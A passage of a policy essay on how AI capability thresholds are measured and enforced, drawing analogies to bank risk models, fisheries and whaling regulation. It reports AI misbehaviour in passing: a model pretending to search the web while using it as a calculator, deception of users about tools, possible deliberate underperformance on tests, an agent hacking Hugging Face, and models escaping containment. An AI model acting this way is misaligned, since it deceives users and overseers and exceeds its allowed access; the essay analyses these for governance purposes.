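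In both cases a low reading saves the company money now but may harm other people later if it is wrong. The checks on banks are much stronger. As *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) explains, since 2011 American supervisors have expected independent validation, continuous monitoring and comparison of predictions with outcomes. Their approach assumes that a model stays stable between reviews. German banks had to use a risk model for three years before supervisors would approve it, while few AI models stay at the frontier for even one year.

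Developers also have a different incentive from banks. A bank saves a little capital each time it lowers a risk estimate. A developer gains nothing from a lower score while its model is far below a threshold, but near the threshold a slightly lower score can avoid months of delay. Any distortion should therefore be concentrated among models near the threshold, which matter most.

### Pressure inside Anthropic

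Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Explaining the change, Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. The pressure came from the old policy's higher thresholds for biological weapons and automated research, because crossing one would have required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought a model could well cross them within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in that time without something close to a pause. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have badly damaged the company and, in Karnofsky's view, done little to benefit the public.

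Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. His testimony is first-hand and partly unflattering to his employer. But he is also the main advocate of the new policy, and the pressure he describes is one of the arguments for dropping the old one. An insider might not notice the effect of that pressure, just as a German loan officer might not notice leaving a bad impression out of a rating.

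Anthropic behaved differently when the response was manageable. In May 2025 it adopted stronger biological safeguards without proof that its models needed them. Karnofsky's solution follows the same logic, because staff can report a risk honestly if the finding no longer forces the company to pause. Anthropic's November announcement that it had met the research threshold fits this idea, though the announcement appeared in a share prospectus, where companies are legally liable for misleading statements. IUCN also protects its assessors by leaving the response to others. Bank regulators instead kept the capital requirement and limited banks' freedom to choose the number.

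### Looking for shaded scores

Researchers had the data to show that German banks underestimated risk. Several banks had rated the same companies, only some of those ratings affected capital requirements, and researchers could see which companies later defaulted. Comparable data do not seem to exist for AI developers.

The first obstacle is that few model scores are checked by a second tester. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In just over half of the 181 cases where several organizations reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than 5%. Most of these benchmarks are public, and developers want to do well on them.

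Developers have reason to prefer low scores on tests of dangerous ability, so comparing their results with outsiders' could help show whether incentives bias their scores. If a company's own scores tended to be higher than outsiders' on coding and lower on weapons, incentives would be a more likely explanation than careless testing. This comparison would need far more overlapping results than developers and outsiders now publish.

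Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives examples of outside researchers getting higher scores than developers did. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said that the scores were not directly comparable. Outside researchers also repeated Meta's hacking tests with better methods and raised one score from 5% to 100%, though the model still was not dangerous. Stein-Perlman calls the examples cherry-picked and considers a systematic analysis impossible with public information.

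Even a large collection of low scores would be hard to interpret. Banks' estimates were suspicious when they consistently leaned one way, but AI testers who fail to draw out a model's full ability nearly always score it too low, whatever their motives. To show that motives matter, researchers would have to show that the errors grow when more depends on the result. Developers also sometimes revise their scores upwards. Google DeepMind raised one research score from about 0.15 to 0.72 by recalculating it to allow for several attempts.

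### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has built something close to a bank's backtest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an existing model, removed the model's last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. To forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, they used an AI grader to count how often its replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, they froze their forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

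OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least that factor, the simulation predicted the direction 92% of the time in the categories that OpenAI's older tests also covered, compared with 54% for the older tests. But for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they expect to reduce.

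This differs from the Basel backtest in three ways. A bank with too many exceptions must hold more capital, while OpenAI faces no set penalty for a bad forecast. OpenAI also used the same grader before and after release, so a grader that missed half of all deceptive replies would miss them in both counts, and the forecast would still look accurate. Finally, the forecasts concern how a model behaves with ordinary users, while a capability threshold concerns what a determined group could get out of it.

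Outsiders cannot easily repeat the exercise because users' conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence is often available only to the companies that built the models. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough for an outside auditor to catch a very misleading forecast.

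### Several testers, one model

The Basel Committee measured disagreement between banks by having them assess the same portfolios. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, has tried the same method with AI. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B, and the network published the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

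| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after checking the code | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The mathematics gap came from limits on answer length and from how each team's software read the answers. With a threshold of 90%, fixing the software would have moved the model across it. On the reading test, the American team had spent more time improving its prompts. The British and American teams each estimated a margin of error below half a point, but their scores were 9.4 points apart. The Pacific fish assessments also understated their uncertainty.

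The network has published two more exercises, the latest on AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes hacking tests on two models. Most changes to the settings had little effect, and the choice of benchmark mattered most. On one benchmark, a model solved about half of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so a developer that allowed only one attempt could report a much lower score than one that allowed ten.

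These exercises produce fewer independent measurements than their membership suggests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten member institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the reports do not record it running any model. They do not record Canada's institute running one either, so national wealth does not fully explain which institutes run models.

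A bigger limitation is that the exercises compared government institutes only with one another, so they can reveal noise but not whether developers skew their own results in their favor. Checking for that would require developers to give the institutes their unreleased models and the exact tests behind their safety claims, then publish both sets of scores. Companies' concerns about secrecy and the short time before a release make this difficult.

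### A floor under the developer's estimate

Under an AI version of Basel's output floor, a developer would have to apply the stricter of two sets of safeguards, one based on its own tests and the other on a crude rule that outsiders can check. The rule could be based on training compute, or it could require any model that beats an already restricted model on public benchmarks to have the same safeguards as that model.

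The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations partly works this way. The EU presumes that a model above the line poses systemic risk and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk, unless the developer successfully argues that its model is an exception. The developer still has a large say in which safeguards are enough, so the rule sets a minimum for scrutiny more than for protection.

Experts support outside checks on thresholds more than they support using training compute as an indicator. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists about 98 statements in autumn 2024. Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and next that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. They most firmly rejected the statement that companies alone should set them. They disagreed most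 about training compute. Those from private companies tended to oppose using it to select models for further scrutiny, while the others tended to favour it. Respondents widely agreed that compute should not decide on its own whether a risk is unacceptable. A floor based on compute would not require that, since the developer's tests could still call for more than the minimum.

Industry opposition is one obstacle, as it was for limits on banks' models. Another is that a compute floor goes out of date quickly. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a model trained this year with 10²⁵ operations using a third of the computing power next year and a ninth the year after. Regulators would have to keep lowering the floor to cover equally capable models, and each time they would also cover more harmless ones.

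### Data the developer does not control

The closest AI equivalents to Canada's yearly cod survey are the tests that METR and the UK's AI Security Institute run. The institute has had to quickly revise its own estimate of how fast AI hacking ability is growing. In November 2025 it put the doubling time at eight months, and by February 2026 at 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

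Independent data therefore exist, but developers control much of the access needed to collect them. METR had only a limited period in March 2026 to test an early version of Mythos Preview. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That range is equivalent to almost ten months of progress at the recent pace. Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators are independent only if they can choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and continue over time. By that standard, a tester who needs a new invitation for each model has less secure access than a survey ship with a yearly schedule.

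Safeguards can also limit outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organizations could not fully test Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. The better a developer's safeguards work, the less outsiders can learn about the model's underlying ability from the public product. Testers need a version without the safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

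### Trying a rule on simulated models

Whaling scientists tested their catch rule on simulated whale populations before recommending it. An AI version of this test would simulate a series of models whose true abilities are known, add errors to the test scores, and count how often a dangerous model appears before its safeguards are ready.

For example, suppose time horizons double every 3.6 months, safeguards take six months to build, and the developer tests every three months, with one test on the last day it could start building and still finish in time. Test scores have a random error of *s* = 0.5, and the rule requires the developer to start building when the measured horizon reaches a fifth of the dangerous level. The rule then fails to give enough warning about 10% of the time. If testers also consistently get only half of the model's true horizon, it fails about 65% of the time. The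 developer could compensate by moving the trigger to a tenth of the dangerous level, but would then have to build safeguards earlier.

Some work partly addresses this problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates how AI providers respond to public and held-out benchmarks, which addresses gaming but not the timing of safeguards. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts six Basel III mechanisms to AI and sketches a plan to validate the system through exercises.

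This repair faces the fewest obstacles, because running a simulation doesn't require a developer's permission. The work can also start before anyone knows the true size of the errors. The whaling scientists didn't know it either, so they tried a wide range of possible errors. But AI simulations could leave out the possibility that a model underperforms deliberately, much as most of the original whale trials left out partly separate populations.

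### When the worst outcomes are too rare to count

A trading desk produces about 250 results a year, enough to expose a bad model fairly quickly. Severe misuse of AI produces almost none. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack were 1%, a decade would pass without one about 90% of the time; at 5%, it would do so about 60% of the time. Ten years without an attack would therefore provide little evidence about whether developers had underestimated the risk fivefold.

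Deployment simulation has the same weakness. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Finance deals with rare disasters partly through stress tests, which require someone to think of the scenario first. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that with AI agents, analysts generally cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance.

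But trading losses are the easiest case in banking. Bank failures are also rare, and supervisors learn about them from more common events that come earlier, such as missed loan payments. The AI equivalents are attempts to get help with a weapon, requests that safeguards blocked, harmful answers that got through, and small attacks that involved a model. Counting ordinary outcomes can reveal errors that benchmarks miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

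Suppose a developer forecasts that its classifiers will miss 1% of dangerous requests, and they block 2,000 in one month. About 20 should have slipped through. If reviewers later search that month's conversations with a better classifier and find 60, the miss rate was about three times the forecast, too large a gap to plausibly be chance. The developer can learn this from one month of conversations, without an attack having to occur.

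Such counts test the safeguards better than they test the threshold. They show how often people try and how often they get an answer, but not whether the answer would have enabled an amateur to make a weapon. Whether an answer enabled harm is often visible in hacking, because an intrusion either works or fails, but mostly not in biology, where the evidence would still have to come from uplift trials on harmless procedures.

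The counts can also mislead, as trawlers' catch rates did. Blocked requests may rise because there are more attackers or because the classifier has improved, and they may fall because attackers have moved to open models with no safeguards. A developer that searches harder for misuse will find more of it, so regulators who held high counts against developers would reward them for searching less. Developers could make the counts comparable by publishing how many conversations they searched and by what method, much as fisheries scientists record fishing effort alongside the catch.

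## Binding AI triggers now or after measurement improves

Developers are unlikely to publish comparable counts of misuse unless a law makes them. A law could also require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, but the tests behind that trigger can be wrong by a factor of two or more. Lawmakers can wait for better tests, or adopt a binding trigger now and correct it later.

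### The case for waiting

People who argue for waiting usually want to do something else in the meantime. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, then convened experts to work out a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

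After the veto, the newsletter Transformer argued that governments should make companies write and keep if-then commitments, but that it was too early to put particular thresholds into law. It said nobody knew enough about which abilities to look for, how to test for them or how to reduce the danger, so governments should offer guidance for the time being. Koessler and colleagues urged companies to start experimenting with limits on risk and regulators to explore them, but did not want a risk estimate alone to settle a decision.

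The most serious objection to binding early is that a wrong threshold is hard to change. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations reflects the technology of 2023. By 2025 the European Commission was planning to brief governments on an update, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged a change and that the Commission had not committed to one. The law's text as of 27 July 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still has 10²⁵. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, so slow legislation does not fully explain the delay. Basel I's flat risk weight for company loans lasted even longer.

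Official numbers do not always stay fixed, though. ICNAF cut its northern cod quota by more than half between 1974 and 1976 because it had to choose a new quota every year, whereas the EU's figure stays the same unless somebody acts. Voluntary thresholds can be too easy to change. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research four times in less than two years.

Binding thresholds also invite arbitrage. A developer could train a model just below a compute threshold and then let it work longer on each answer, since the EU and California count the computing power used for training but not for answering. But arbitrage is also a reason to doubt that waiting will produce a reliable test. German banks gave lower default estimates when the estimates affected their capital requirements. A test can look reliable for years while nothing depends on it, then become less reliable once a high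 score brings new requirements, and nobody will know how much less until a rule is in force.

False alarms burden the developers of harmless models and may undermine a rule's credibility. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months, and many of them may be no more dangerous than models people already use. If such models keep triggering a rule, developers may treat it as paperwork and legislators may repeal it.

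The older regimes only modestly support this worry. Complaints about IUCN's listing of Atlantic cod as Vulnerable led to a review and higher thresholds, and the Red List survived. Noisy estimates helped discredit the whaling rule of 1974, but members of the International Whaling Commission also disagreed about whether to allow whaling at all. Canada's cod scientists lost much more trust by giving false reassurance.

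### The case for acting early

AI may cause harm before good tests exist. Transformer raised the concern that legislation might take another 24 months after a model had crossed a dangerous line. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in that time.

The EU gained the power to enforce its rules for developers of the most advanced AI models only days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The rules had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). By November, it had formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped containment and whether the EU was affected (European Commission,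 *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

This is better evidence for early powers to investigate than for early capability thresholds. METR's August investigation found that the OpenAI agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have stopped them.

Supporters of early rules also argue that the rules create the staff, data and definitions that measurement needs. There is some evidence for this:

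- The EU appointed a scientific panel in June 2026 that can alert the Commission to dangerous models, and the panel is planning work on evaluations.
- The Commission's AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside testers need, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.
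- New York hired the first full-time employee of its AI oversight office in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. In November the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the state's AI law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

It is too early to say whether any of this has improved a test. The EU's evaluation unit was also small, with 36 people when enforcement began. In banking and fisheries, most improvements took more than a decade, and disasters may have prompted several of them. Rules can also damage the data they depend on, as the herring quotas did by giving skippers a reason to under-report their catches.

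A third argument for acting early is that waiting for agreement lets anyone who expects a rule to be expensive postpone it by disputing the measurements. Spain's commerce minister insisted in 1966 that fishing rules be based on science, and quotas did not come until four years later.

Something close to this has happened with the EU's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in certain regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the timeline. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards that companies could follow to comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In May 2026 lawmakers amended the Act, partly because the standards were missing, and postponed the rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

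No evidence suggests that anyone stalled on purpose, and companies could fairly complain that nobody had explained how to comply. But companies that dislike a rule now know that late standards can delay it.

The same Act also shows that lawmakers did not have to wait. The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025 without any technical standards. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, and relied instead on a voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant developers signed.

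Starting early left developers with a large say in what the rules meant. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because companies partly decide what counts as "safe" and when they have tested enough. Three civil society groups complain in an open letter, summarized in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check companies' compute use and test results itself.

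### Regimes that waited

Banking, fisheries and whaling offer no example of a regime that waited for good measurements and then adopted a trigger that worked. The International Whaling Commission came closest. It halted commercial whaling while its scientists developed a better catch rule, but it never used the rule, so good measurement was not enough to produce a binding trigger.

The whales were much safer during the wait than the haddock off New England had been in the late 1960s, when fleets kept fishing while governments spent four years agreeing on quotas. Stock assessments improved during that delay, but by then the haddock were already badly depleted.

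Waiting is therefore much less risky if the dangerous activity stops or slows in the meantime. AI developers can mostly keep building and releasing stronger models while the tests improve, so they are closer to the haddock fleets than to the whalers. Anthropic's voluntary pause on releasing new advanced models is an exception.

A successful example of waiting for better measurement may exist in an industry where measurement was never controversial, which would make it easy to overlook. But among the regimes with weak measurements, there is no evidence that a good rule follows once the science is ready.

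### A decision over two periods

Some arithmetic helps show what the choice depends on. Suppose lawmakers are looking at two periods of a few years each. In the first, a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the available test misses 40% of dangerous models and flags 30% of harmless ones. In the second, the chance of danger is 20%, and a better test misses 10% of dangerous models and flags 5% of harmless ones. Nobody has measured these error rates for real AI tests, so all the figures are assumptions.

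Safeguards cost one unit whenever the rule requires them, whether or not the model needed them. A dangerous model without safeguards costs L units. If *p* is the chance of danger, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the expected cost per model with a rule in force is

pmL + p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

and the expected cost without a rule is pL. In the first period, the rule costs 0.02L + 0.315 and having no rule costs 0.05L.

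Lawmakers can adopt the rule at once or wait until the second period. The table gives the total expected cost over both periods for three values of L, with the lower cost in bold.

| What happens to the tests | Choice | L = 5 | L = 20 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They improve anyway, and the rule keeps up | Act now | 0.74 | **1.34** | **4.54** |
| | Wait | **0.57** | 1.62 | 7.22 |
| They improve anyway, but an early rule is stuck with the old test | Act now | 1.18 | 2.68 | 10.68 |
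| | Wait | **0.57** | **1.62** | **7.22** |
| They improve only if a rule exists | Act now | **0.74** | **1.34** | **4.54** |
| | Wait | 1.01 | 2.96 | 13.36 |

If the tests improve anyway and lawmakers keep the rule up to date, costs in the second period are the same under either choice, so only the first period matters. Acting now is then better if a missed danger costs more than about 10.5 times as much as the safeguards. That threshold would be about 50 if the chance of danger in the first period were 1%, and 3 if it were 20%.

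An early rule that is never updated is worse than waiting in every column, even the one where missing a dangerous model does the most harm, because the old test keeps missing 40% of dangerous models as they become more common. This is the best argument for delay, but it assumes that legislators who passed a poor rule will neither fix it nor add a better one.

If the tests improve only once a rule exists, acting now is better in every column, because a government that waits would start its rule in the second period with the same poor test. This holds even when a missed danger costs only five times as much as the safeguards.

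Both effects probably occur to some degree. When L is 20, acting now is better unless the chance that an early rule gets stuck is more than about 21 percentage points higher than the chance that tests will not improve without one.

That second chance probably differs between kinds of test. METR improved its measurements of software ability without any law requiring it. Testing safeguards against weapons misuse requires unreleased models and private conversations that only developers have, so progress there is more likely to need a legal right of access.

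L also depends on the response. Anthropic found the burden of its stronger biological safeguards reasonable, so the harm from a missed danger could easily be hundreds of times larger. Security good enough to stop state-backed thieves, however, might mean something close to a pause in development. A response that costs ten times as much cuts L to a tenth, which can take it below the break-even point. The case for binding developers early is therefore stronger where the response is inexpensive, such as reporting, outside testing or filters on dangerous requests. A rule that would automatically halt development because of one poor test calls for more caution.

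The table leaves out some considerations on both sides. Many developers already have voluntary safeguards, which reduces what a rule can add. But companies bear more of the cost of safeguards than of the harm, so they will tend to wait longer than recommended in the table.

### Training compute as a first filter

The laws passed so far fall between a binding capability trigger and no rule. The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models or developers to cover. Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before testing the model, for example by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the share of that time they are busy. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 90 days and are busy 35% of the time, they perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If they were in fact busy 45% of the time, the total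 would be 3.5 × 10²⁵, or 29% higher. That error is small compared with the errors in time horizons.

It is harder for a regulator to check the developer's figure. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, examines how hard it is to verify training runs, including undeclared ones.

The EU's compute threshold is only a presumption, which a developer can contest by showing what its model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also classify a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. American bank supervisors can similarly move a bank into a lower category whatever its capital ratio. So the EU uses compute much as Koessler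 and colleagues recommended, as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look.

Another study in the *Collection* proposes a filter that measures ability more directly. It would combine models' scores on a set of general benchmarks into one number and compare it with that of a reference model chosen by the regulator. However, benchmarks become less useful as models approach full marks. By 2025, the best models were already close to full marks on two of the suggested tests, HumanEval, for programming, and the hardest level of MATH. A regulator would have to keep replacing the tests, though that may be no harder than updating a compute threshold. With either filter, the regulator could reserve more expensive safety tests for the models it flags, as Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend.

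### Frameworks, incident reports and audits

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a safety framework if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has over $500 million in annual revenue. The framework must explain how the developer defines and tests its capability thresholds and responds when a model may pose a catastrophic risk. California does not set the thresholds, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if the developer fails to follow its own framework.

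The law therefore makes a developer's voluntary triggers enforceable without the state having to decide which test to trust. It also gives developers a reason to write vague thresholds, because precise ones are easier to break. A developer can rewrite an inconvenient threshold if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A single fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest company with these duties. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million and restrict access to its models, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

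New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and also requires developers to publish a framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary without details of individual cases.

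These reports could supply the outcome data that AI measurement lacks, but California's definitions are too narrow for that. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify. Requiring an injury makes the reports a late signal, as reported capital was in 2008.

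The EU's definition may have gaps too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) finds that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the requirement. Lawmakers could fix this with little effort by requiring reports of near misses, such as a model leaving its test environment or a dangerous answer getting past the filters.

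Few people are qualified to audit AI, which raises the question of when to require audits. A draft of California's law would have required yearly independent audits only from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law has no audit requirement. An Illinois law takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026) and will require yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

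A law that fixes a date several years ahead gives auditors reason to expect customers, so it can help create the skills it depends on. But legislators can postpone the date if those skills do not appear, as the EU's high-risk rules show.

| Design | In force in December 2026 | Passed, but not yet in force | Voluntary or only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | EU (10²⁵), California (10²⁶) | New York (10²⁶) | An updated EU figure |
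| Published safety framework | California | New York | |
| Incident reports | EU, California | New York | |
| Yearly independent audits | | Illinois (from 2028) | Dropped from California's bill |
| Safeguards unless a developer can rule out danger | | | Some developers' own policies |
| Wider buffers for poorer data | | | No law in the EU, California or New York |
| Dated review of the definitions | California (first due by 1 January 2027) | | |

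### Triggers that allow for doubt

A trigger could also take effect whenever a developer cannot rule out danger. Neither the EU's compute threshold nor the two states' laws set such a rule for capabilities, though California could enforce one that a developer had written into its own framework. Anthropic acted on this principle when it adopted stronger biological safeguards in 2025.

In the example above, lawmakers could use the poor test more cautiously by lowering the score that triggers the rule. If the scores of harmless and dangerous models follow normal distributions with the same spread, cutting the miss rate from 40% to 10% raises the false alarm rate from 30% to about 70%. The expected cost in the first period becomes 0.005L + 0.71. This improves on the original trigger only if the loss from a missed danger is more than about 26 times the cost of the safeguards. A rule that flags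 most harmless models is therefore reasonable if it requires filters on dangerous requests, but hard to justify if it halts development.

The buffer could be wider when the evidence is weaker. Suppose a law required stronger safeguards when the upper end of a model's estimated time horizon passed 40 hours. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR tested, with an upper end of 55 hours, would have triggered the rule. A model with an estimate of 25 hours and an upper end of 35 would not. Developers would have a reason to pay for better tests, as whalers had a reason to support surveys under the 1994 catch rule. They would also have a reason to understate the uncertainty, so the law would have to specify how to calculate the range or require someone other than the developer to calculate it.

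### Review dates

In the table, waiting was always better only when the rule was stuck, so having a way to update the rule matters more than the number chosen first. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered and whether developers can tell in advance. But the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to make. Amendments proposed for the vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model directly from 2027, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold itself and must do so "when necessary", but the law sets no date for it to decide.

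Combining the two would give a regulator the power to change the number and a deadline. The whaling rule goes further by lowering the catch limit automatically if nobody has done a survey for ten years. An AI law could similarly make a threshold stricter if the regulator missed a review. Developers, who can press for a review more effectively than anyone else, would then want it to happen on time. If the threshold expired instead, its opponents could remove it just by delaying the review.
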